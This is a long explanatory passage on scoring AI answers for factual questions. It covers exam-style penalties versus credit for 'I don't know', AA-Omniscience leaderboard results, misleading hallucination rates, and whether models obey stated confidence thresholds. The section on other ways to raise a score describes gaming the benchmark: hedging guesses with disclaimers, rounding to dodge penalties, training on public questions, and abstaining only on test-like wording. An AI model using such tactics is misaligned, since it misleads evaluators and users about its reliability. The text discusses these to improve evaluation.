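### Why a ranking is not enough

The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order matches most people's intuitions, but Kalai and colleagues call it vague, and the formula shows why. If we leave out hedged answers and score a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as 0 and no answer as A, the threshold for answering is (A − 0)/(1 − 0), or A. The ranking requires only that A lie between 0 and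 1, so it allows a model to answer whenever it has a 2% chance of being right or to wait until it has a 98% chance.

Ranking a wrong answer below no answer conflicts with percent correct, which gives both the same score. The bystander's case is an exception, because there a wrong answer can be better than none.

A ranking of outcomes also isn't enough to decide how a model should respond when its answer may be wrong. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. As in the cost model, but without numbers, OpenAI calls for more caution as doubt grows and as the possible consequences rise from embarrassment to serious physical harm. In one of the document's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI rejects both a guess of ibuprofen and the reply "I can't answer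 that." The approved reply explains that the label is unreadable and asks for the name of the medication. This is more useful to the user than a bare refusal, so it raises A and with it the threshold for guessing.

OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, reorganising the guidance around five values, one of which is minimising harm, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

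Scoring harms by severity requires choosing a weight for each level, and the reasons for the choice may have little to do with users. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24 in their main score. They tried many sets of weights and chose these because small adjustments barely changed how the models ranked. That is a sensible way to keep a leaderboard stable, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one for any patient.

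No single penalty can suit everyone, even among people who ask the same question. "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" may come from a nursing student checking flashcards or from someone in pain with the packet open. A tester who sets L = 3 asks for more caution than the student needs and less than the person in pain needs. Averaging over several penalties makes the score depend less on any one of them, but it still requires a guess about how common each kind of user is. Publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions lets readers apply their own penalty. But those numbers come from one level of caution, so they don't show whether the model would have abstained for the person in pain if it had been told what was at stake.

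## Marking schemes that give credit for "I don't know"

Examiners had to deal with guessing long before AI developers did. A student who knows nothing and ticks boxes at random on a test with five options per question will get about a fifth of them right. The traditional remedy, formula scoring, subtracts a fraction of the wrong answers from the right ones. With k options per question,

score = right − wrong/(k − 1).

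On a question with k options, a blind guess gains 1 point with probability 1/k and loses 1/(k − 1) of a point with probability (k − 1)/k, so on average it is worth 1/k − 1/k = 0. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a point. The SAT, the American college admission test, deducted that much for a wrong multiple-choice answer until 2016.

### What exam penalties turned out to measure

In the terms used for AI systems, the SAT's error penalty was L = 1/4, which gives an answering threshold of 20%, the success rate of a blind guess among five options. A student who could rule out even one option did better to answer, because a guess among the remaining four was worth 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of a point on average. The penalty removes only the average gain from blind guessing. Over 20 blind guesses, luck still typically moves a score about two points up or down.

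The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped the deduction when it redesigned the test in 2016. It wanted simpler scoring and for students to give their best answer to every question. Under the old rule, students had to decide whether to risk a quarter of a point on an answer, and those who skipped questions they partly knew lost marks for a reason unrelated to their knowledge.

Studies suggest that penalties for wrong answers make test takers skip questions, and that they affect some people more than others. Katherine Baldiga's *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014) gave volunteers practice questions from SAT history tests. When there was no penalty, everyone answered every question. When there was a small penalty and the task was presented as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well and were equally confident.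 Differences in attitude to risk explained only part of the gap. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) examined Chile's national college entrance exam before and after it stopped deducting points for wrong answers. After the change, the gap between men and women in skipped questions shrank by 70%, and the gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates.

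The exam evidence shows that penalising wrong answers produces a score that mixes knowledge with caution. This is a drawback for an examiner who wants to measure only knowledge of history, but it is a reason to use penalties when grading AI systems, because someone choosing a system does want to know how readily it guesses. However, two systems can reach the same score with very different amounts of knowledge and caution.

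The exam formula would do little to discourage an AI system from guessing, because most factual benchmarks ask open questions. The penalty needed to make a blind guess worth zero on average shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. For a stranger's birthday, it is 1/364 of a point. The penalties of 1 or 3 points on AI tests are instead meant to reflect the harm a false answer does.

### Schemes for AI systems

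The simplest scheme is the net score, the number of right answers minus L times the number of wrong ones. Testers usually set L = 1, so a system gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

SimpleQA's builders proposed a different summary, the F-score. It is the harmonic mean of percent correct and precision when answering, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. With c right answers, w wrong ones and a abstentions, it works out as

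F = 2c/(2c + 2w + a).

Suppose a system replaces one abstention with an answer that has probability p of being right. The numerator of F grows by 2p on average and the denominator by 1, so F rises if p is greater than F/2. This threshold is never above 50%, and it is lowest for the weakest systems, which oddly encourages the systems that know least to guess the most. To raise its score, a system with an F-score of 40% should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 20%, while one with an F-score of 90% should abstain when its chance is below 45%.

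These two schemes rank GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differently in the first SimpleQA results. GPT-4o had the higher percent correct, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the higher precision. GPT-4o leads on the F-score, at about 38% to 35%, but is well behind on right minus wrong, at about −23 to −7 per hundred questions.

A third scheme scores wrong answers 0 and gives partial credit for "I don't know". If the credit is 0.75 points, a system should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, because below that the guaranteed 0.75 is more than it can expect to score by answering.

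Some tests of longer work penalize errors but give no credit for declining to answer. In its version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives a document no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This raises the standard for a correct answer, but a document with an invented case still scores the same as an admission that the task was too difficult. A system that is likely to fail therefore loses no points by bluffing, just as under percent-correct grading.

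### Why a penalty and a credit are the same thing

Deducting points for errors sounds harsher than paying for abstentions, but the two schemes are identical apart from scale. Start with the penalty scheme, in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Add L to every mark, then divide every mark by 1 + L:

- right: (1 + L)/(1 + L) = 1
- abstention: (0 + L)/(1 + L) = L/(1 + L) = t
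- wrong: (−L + L)/(1 + L) = 0

Adding L to the mark for each question and dividing by 1 + L turns the penalty scheme into the credit scheme, with the credit equal to the answering threshold t. On a test with N questions, a total of S under the penalty becomes (S + LN)/(1 + L) under the credit. Every system's total is increased by the same constant and divided by the same positive number, so the ranking of systems and the reply with the best expected mark stay the same. A credit of t corresponds to a penalty of L = t/(1 − t). The proof requires only that all systems take the same questions and that every reply is classed as correct, wrong or "I don't know".

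System A got 60 questions right and 40 wrong. System B got 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstained on 40. The comparison below marks each system both ways.

| L | t | A with penalty | B with penalty | A with credit | B with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 3/4 | −60 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

As before, the ranking flips at L = 1/3, where 60 − 40L = 50 − 10L. In the credit form, it flips at t = 1/4, where 60 = 50 + 40t, which is equivalent to L = 1/3. The credit form is easier to follow because A never abstains, so its score stays at 60.

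The two forms look different to a reader because a system that declines every question scores 0 under any penalty but 75 out of 100 under a credit of 0.75. A score of 75 looks absurd for a system that has answered nothing, but that system beats System A at this setting in both forms.

### Results on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* uses a net score with L = 1 as its main figure. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, grouped into business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and Artificial Analysis tested them on models from many developers to make sure they were hard. Models answer from memory, without web access. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how many points they lose for an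 error.

The score, called the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (right − wrong)/all questions.

Partially correct answers and abstentions count as 0. The scale runs from −100, for a system that is wrong every time, to 100. A score of 0 can mean that the system gave as many right answers as wrong ones or that it never answered.

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest percent correct, both at 39%, against 36% for Claude. But GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right, which works out to an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science, so the overall leader was not the best choice for medical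 questions.

A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for each wrong answer instead of a whole one. It is less of a flaw than it looks, because the models below zero were wrong more often than right on these questions. Someone who acted on every answer, and who lost as much from an error as they gained from a right answer, would have been better off without those models' answers. The result doesn't show that those models were worse than nothing in ordinary use, because the questions were selected for difficulty. No model declined every question, and the two lowest attempt rates were 42% and 65%.

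By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, answering 57% of the questions correctly, but it came third on the index with 20, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. Artificial Analysis (2026) described GPT-5.5 as its most accurate model yet on the test, but behind the best on hallucination. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives the three models' hallucination rates. Multiplying a model's hallucination rate by the share of questions it did not answer correctly gives the share it answered wrongly, and subtracting that share from its accuracy gives the index. The accuracy figures for Gemini and Claude, the "wrong" column and the last column are calculated this way, per hundred questions.

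| Model, April 2026 | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Index (L = 1) | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 86% | 37 | 20 | −276 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 50% | 22 | 33 | −146 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 36% | 20 | 26 | −131 |

GPT-5.5 gave about two more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini, but also about 15 more wrong ones. It scores higher than Gemini only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a ninth of the credit for a right one.

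By the start of September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had taken the lead on the *AA-Omniscience* index with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy at 67%.

Artificial Analysis says that scores on version 1.1, from October, are not directly comparable with those on the previous version, and most models score lower on the new one. It dropped the questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected those that were ambiguous or wrong, which left 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The index is now called the Net Score. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46.

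Fable 5.1, with an accuracy of 68%, must have given about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, gave about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Leaving aside partially correct answers, Carbon was right about 93% of the time when it answered, and Fable about 76%. A year earlier, the best model gave barely more right answers than wrong ones, on questions that were easier for most models. So models have improved a lot, including at declining questions they would otherwise get wrong.

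### Why a low hallucination rate can mislead

Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate measures how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of saying "I don't know". This can be very different from how often the model is wrong on the questions it answers.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a system either gets wrong or declines. A system that gets 90 questions out of 100 right and 9 wrong, and declines 1, has a rate of 9/10, or 90%. Another that gets 1 right and 9 wrong, and declines 90, has a rate of 9/99, or about 9%. Both gave nine false answers, but about 91% of the first system's answers are true, compared with 10% of the second's.

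A model similar to the second system had the lowest hallucination rate on the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in September 2026, at 1%. The model, MiniCPM5-1B from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, is tiny by current standards, with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training). Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that it declined the vast majority of the questions. Its index was −1, so more of its few answers were wrong than right. Other models of about its size guessed freely and scored between −70 and −89. MiniCPM5-1B behaved much better than these, but it was still unsuitable for looking up facts.

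At least one reader misread this result. On the model's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a user asked why the model was beating the leading commercial ones with almost no hallucinations, called it nearly ideal for retrieving knowledge, and offered to add the result to its description. The developers at OpenBMB replied that a small model can get a good rate by often refusing to answer, and that the figure needs to be read together with accuracy and the share of questions answered, which is why they had left it out of their own claims.

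OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, is a less extreme example of the same problem. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% of all the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 22%, far below GPT-5.5's 86% on the same version of the test. But only about 28% of the answers it attempted were right, compared with about 61% for GPT-5.5. A user who chose MiniCPM5-2B for its lower hallucination rate would have been misled much more often per answer.

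The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 68 questions right, gets 22 wrong, and declines 10, which is roughly how Fable 5.1 does on version 1.1. Its rate is 22/32, or 68.8%. If it learns the answer to one of the questions it declined, it still gives 22 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 22/31, or 71.0%.

The hallucination rate also affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. The current version gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. In the example, the newly learned fact adds 0.10 points for accuracy and subtracts 0.11 for hallucination, so the model's overall score falls very slightly. A system that declined every AA-Omniscience question would get the full 5 points for non-hallucination. That is small next to the scores of leading models,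 but large at the low end of the table, where the best open model using fewer than 4 billion parameters at a time scored only 11 on the whole index in early December 2026. Weighting the Net Score instead would avoid both problems.

### Other ways to raise a score

Precision when answering is the easiest measure to exploit, since a system can answer only the questions it finds trivial. Net scores are harder to exploit because a system gives up a possible point each time it declines a question. They are most vulnerable to replies that the grader treats as neutral.

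The instructions for *AA-Omniscience*'s grader include a question about who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The reference answer is Carl Ginet. The sample reply says that the speaker doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, and the grader is to mark it "not attempted". A reply that named two wrong philosophers after the same disclaimer would presumably get the same mark. A developer could therefore train a model to keep making its weaker guesses but attach "I don't know" to them. Right or wrong, those guesses wouldn't change the model's index score, and its hallucination rate would fall. Whether that is cheating depends on what readers do with the disclaimer. If they take it seriously, two candidate names may be more useful than none.

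Vague answers also avoid the penalty for errors. If the reference figure is 24.8, an answer of 25 gets "partially correct" and neither gains nor loses points on the index, while an answer of 24.6 risks losing a full point. A model that rounds whenever it is unsure will look less prone to hallucination than one that gives a precise figure.

Developers can also train on the test. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private for this reason and publishes a sample for others to use. When version 1.1 came out, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models, according to Artificial Analysis. Later testers can use this difference as a baseline, since a model that does much better on the public questions was probably trained on them.

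Every question in the test comes with the instruction that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, which few people add to their own questions. Even with private test questions, a developer could raise a model's score on the index by training it to abstain when it sees wording like this, without making it any more careful the rest of the time.

### One penalty for every user

Jackson and colleagues say that the index aligns scores with a model's expected usefulness in real use. That holds for a user whose answering threshold is 50%, which is what L = 1 means. The parent with a pharmacist on the phone needed about 99%, and the friends at a quiz about 9%. In its launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience*, the company argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in work such as coding a new feature. Within factual questions, though, the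 index deducts one point for every error. Halving the penalty, as Jackson and colleagues suggest, would move the threshold to 33% for everyone.

How much the choice of penalty matters depends on which systems are being compared. In April, GPT-5.5 came first at L = 0, Gemini at L = 1 and Claude at L = 9, though at L = 9 all three scored so far below zero that a user would have done better without any of them. In the version 1.1 results, Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.1 at any penalty above about 0.5, because it gives fewer right answers but makes far fewer errors. At L = 9 it scores about 17, while Fable scores −130. Most people who can't check an answer have a threshold well above the 35% or so at which the two systems swap places, so for them the fixed penalty ranks the better system first.

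The fixed penalty does more damage if developers tune a model to maximize the index, because the model will then answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. For a user with L = 9, an answer given at 60% confidence is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, yet it raises the model's expected score on the test.

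## Whether models adjust to a stated penalty

A model tuned to a single penalty suits only users whose losses from a wrong answer match that penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty beside each question, so that one model can guess for the friends at a quiz and hold back for the parent with the medicine. System A, for example, would score 60 at L = 0 if it answered everything, and 20 at L = 3 if it withheld its 40 least confident answers. If it answered everything under both penalties, it would score 60 and −60. If it withheld those 40 answers under both, it would score 50 and 20.

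*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) quotes the wording that Kalai and colleagues add to a question. For L = 3, it begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and then gives an abstention 75% of the credit for a correct answer. For L = 0, the instruction is never to abstain and to make a best guess.

Moon argues that a model can follow such a rule only if it will actually abstain, has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compares that estimate with the stated threshold. A poor total score doesn't show which of these conditions is unmet.

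### Four leading models of 2025

Kalai and colleagues added the rule to the SimpleQA questions and gave them to the same four models, with and without the consistency check. The table shows points per hundred questions.

| Model | L = 0, no check | L = 0, check | L = 1, no check | L = 1, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
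| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

The check lowered percent correct for all four models when the researchers left the grading rule unstated, but it raised all four models' scores when they stated the rule, even with no penalty (L = 0). Because abstaining is pointless at L = 0, the researchers changed the check there, so that a model whose two answers disagreed picked the better one instead of withholding both. A developer could do the same on an ordinary percent-correct test, so the gain of one or two points doesn't come from caution. The benefit of the open rubric is that a developer can use the cautious check when errors are penalized and drop it when they aren't, without losing percent correct.

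Stating the rule also helped without any check. At L = 1 it raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, with smaller gains for the other two. When told to guess, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 37% correct to 46%. GPT-5-mini went from abstaining on 63.2% of the questions to abstaining on 1.5%, and it got 21.8% right. That was slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, so the older model's small lead on percent correct had come from guessing more often. Per hundred questions, GPT-5-mini gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones, so roughly nine in ten of the answers it had withheld were wrong.

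The four models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but they didn't abstain enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, every model without the check scored below zero, worse than if it had always abstained, so its precision was below the threshold. At L = 9, the models were told to abstain when less than 90% confident, yet fewer than 90% of their answers were right. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. The models could also have had reasonable estimates of their accuracy but not applied the threshold to them.

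### Abstaining more without following the threshold

Moon tried to separate these explanations in small open models. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training) from four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The short factual questions came from two public collections, TriviaQA and PopQA. On 500 of them, Moon varied the stated threshold and, separately, included or left out the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

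At a threshold of 75%, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise it. The table gives abstention rates for the 12 checkpoints and for some of the other models Moon tested.

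| Model | Rule only, 50% | Rule only, 90% | Rule and line, 50% | Rule and line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, finished version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, finished version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

With the extra line, the models abstained 91% of the time at the 75% threshold, and just as often when the penalty for an error was a third as large. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when Moon stated no rule. A high abstention rate at a single threshold is therefore not evidence that a model is following that threshold. Abstention also varied with the wording of the rule, and two paraphrases at 75% gave rates of 35% and 10%.

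Individual decisions are more informative. A model whose estimate for a question stays the same should never decline the question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this rule on 13.5% of the questions on average, and the worst checkpoint broke it on 40%.

With the line, such reversals were rare. The abstention rate may have stayed flat because the models put their chance of being right below 50% on nearly every question, in which case they were following the rule when they declined nearly everything at every threshold. Moon accepts that the results are largely consistent with this explanation. It would mean the models were badly miscalibrated rather than disobedient, since better use of their own judgements would have justified answering 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold. Abstention also had little room to rise from 93%, but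 it hardly changed even in models that started well below that, such as Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B.

Moon tested the comparison step directly by supplying the probability. Each checkpoint was given a question, its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was right, and the rule, and then chose whether to give the answer. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the model should give it at a 50% threshold and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the checkpoints averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. So these models had trouble applying a threshold even when they didn't need to estimate anything. The result is less clear for the Tulu and SmolLM models, which gave their own estimate of the answer about as much weight as the supplied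 probability.

### What carries over to larger models

On a set of SimpleQA questions, none of Moon's four finished models abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas the leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon also found that in three model families the larger model responded more to the threshold when given the probability. But skill at the arithmetic evidently isn't enough, because Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which scored 0.46 and 0.31 on that test, barely changed how often they abstained on real questions.

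Some larger models are also sensitive to wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers gave models 1,000 four-option questions with thresholds from 0 to 100%. The prompt used for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced more than 80% abstention at the 100% threshold. GPT-4o, by contrast, abstained too often at a low threshold. According to Moon's summary, it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, where it should have answered all of them because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

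The four leading models date from 2025, and answers have become more reliable since then. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon scores above zero even at L = 9. This score doesn't show whether the model would answer more often if a tester stated a smaller penalty.

### Payoffs, confidence and principles

A more elaborate prompt might help a model apply the rule. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the model to state its confidence and told it that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The prompt also included five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model abstained, the researchers then made it give its best guess, to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

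With a stated penalty, the share of wrong answers among those given on PopQA fell from 53% to 36% for GPT-5 mini, from 44% to 32% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 68% to 52% for Llama 3 8B, compared with simply asking the question. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. This selective withholding is much better than the result of telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, which made Llama decline 99.8% of the questions.

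The three models still answered too often under the stated scoring. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0.4, so answering was the better choice only if the chance of being right, p, satisfied p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 70%. Only 64%, 68% and 48% of the models' answers were right, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

Results with more extreme payoffs make it harder to believe that the models were calculating. In runs with GPT-5 mini without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 70% to above 99%. The share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, the share fell to 28.5%. But a right answer earned only 1 point, so the model should have abstained every time, and it still gave about two thirds of the answers it had right. Moon suggests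 that models respond more to whether abstaining earns a reward than to the size of the reward. For Gemini and Llama, the biggest improvement came from adding the principles, which contain no numbers.

Zong and colleagues report that their prompt selected answers 28.7% better on average than the strongest alternative that answered the same number of questions, but the results varied widely by model. For comparison, the researchers ranked the answers by each model's stated confidence and kept the top ones. The prompt did about 78% better than this method for Llama, 16% better for Gemini and 8% worse for GPT-5 mini.

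### Training the model or filtering its answers

Terven and colleagues compared stating the rule with two other remedies in Qwen3-14B. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted questions under stated thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and received rewards based on whether it was right, wrong or abstained. They ran four versions of this training three times each. The second left the model unchanged. A separate step estimated the chance that each answer was right, and the system showed the answer only if the estimate was above the threshold.

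They tried two such filters. For the simple one, they asked the original model whether its answer was correct and used 500 graded questions to turn its response into a realistic probability. The trained one was a copy of the model that had learned from 8,000 graded answers to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which weren't used in the reinforcement learning. Scores are per hundred questions, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

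| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | −27.86 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.91 | −2.25 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.42 | −3.08 |
| Trained filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.25 | −1.20 |

Stating the rule worked worst by far. Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious but hardly more responsive to the threshold. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions the model answered fell by only about two percentage points, and it fell just as much in a version whose rewards ignored the stated threshold. With the trained filter, the same increase cut the share from about 41% to 21%.

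The arithmetic of the training suggests one reason. An answer earns c − t, where c is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same question. If all of those replies are answers, the comparison is

(c − t) − (average c − t) = c − average c,

and the threshold cancels out. The model learns about the penalty only from questions where some of its attempts abstain. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains their results, and differences between runs were too large to establish that any version of the training was better than another.

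Moon instead trained OLMo 3 on examples of when to answer and when to decline. After training on thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of the questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds largely fixed this problem, and the model answered 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered 93% of the questions at a threshold of 75%. These failures don't show that training can't work, because the same approach worked better in Qwen2.5-7B, which scored better than it would have by always abstaining at a threshold it hadn't trained on. Moon also cites an earlier experiment in which models each trained for a single penalty did better than an outside threshold when the penalty was high.

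An advantage of an outside threshold is that raising it can't make the system answer more questions, because the system compares the same estimate with a higher bar. An outside threshold can also be worthwhile when penalties are small. Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had open models attempt 30 competition mathematics problems and withheld any answer if the model gave one of its digits a probability below 99%. For the model Phi-4-reasoning-plus, this removed an average of 0.8 right answers and 3.8 wrong ones. Withholding these answers lowered the score slightly, from 22.2 to 21.4, when errors had no penalty, but raised it from 14.3 to 17.3 when each error lost a point.

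A filter's estimates can be unreliable on a different set of questions from the one it learned from. Both filters in the table learned from TriviaQA, and both did worse than always abstaining on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Moon found the same problem when moving a filter from TriviaQA to PopQA at a threshold of 75%. A filter moved from PopQA to TriviaQA was too cautious but did no harm. An operator therefore needs graded questions similar to the ones users will ask, and has to run an extra scoring step on every answer. Where both are available, an outside threshold is the best supported of the three remedies. Stating the rule in the prompt requires almost nothing extra and clearly helped the leading models, but operators shouldn't rely on a prompt alone to achieve 90% reliability.

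### Users who state no threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, because users rarely state a threshold. They add that such tests could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, if testers could settle on suitable penalties for different questions.

Someone else can sometimes state the threshold for the user. A company that runs a medicines helpline knows what its callers ask about, so it can put a rule in the model's instructions or filter its answers. A general chatbot gets the same question about the maximum dose of paracetamol from a nursing student and a person in pain, and neither states a threshold. Good results with an open rubric show that a model can be careful when told to be, but not that it will be careful when the person in pain asks without stating a threshold. A tester can check this by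 giving the model the same questions without the rule.

The total score alone isn't enough to judge even how models respond to a stated rule. This table shows results for two of Moon's methods, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The filter used graded answers from the test questions themselves, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: answered | "I abstain" line: right when answering | Outside filter: answered | Outside filter: right when answering |
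|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At the 75% threshold, the two methods scored within half a point of each other per hundred questions. Only results at several thresholds show that the filter adjusted and the prompted models didn't. A grader should therefore report coverage and precision at each threshold, along with how often the model declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one. Making the model guess after it abstains, as Zong and colleagues did, shows how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly.

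Graders also need to say what they counted as an abstention. For one of Moon's models, an AI grader classed 20% of the replies as abstentions, while a search for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence found 1%. Graders who test with a single prompt should also repeat the test at least once with the prompt reworded, because a request for brevity was enough to undo the caution Moon had trained into OLMo 3.

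## Partial credit for answers that express doubt

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a local bridge opened, and it replies "probably 1987, but check". If a grader can mark replies only as right, wrong or abstained, none of its categories fits this reply. SimpleQA's grader would treat it the same as "1987" alone, while the one in *Cortex* might treat it like "I don't know". Neither mark records that the user received both an answer and a reason to check it.

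To mark such a reply fairly, a grader has to score the doubt it expresses as well as the date it gives. Scoring the doubt is easiest when the system states it as a number.

### Scoring a stated probability

A proper scoring rule marks a stated confidence against the outcome in such a way that honesty earns the best mark on average. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the best-known example, the Brier score, to train language models. Glenn Brier published it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write q for the stated confidence, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

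(q − a)²,

so lower is better. The table shows the loss for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Honesty gives the lowest expected loss, 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while claiming certainty gives 0.40. The same holds for any probability p of being right, because the expected loss is

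p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the loss were the distance between q and a, a system with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected loss of 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%, so it would score better on average by overstating its confidence.

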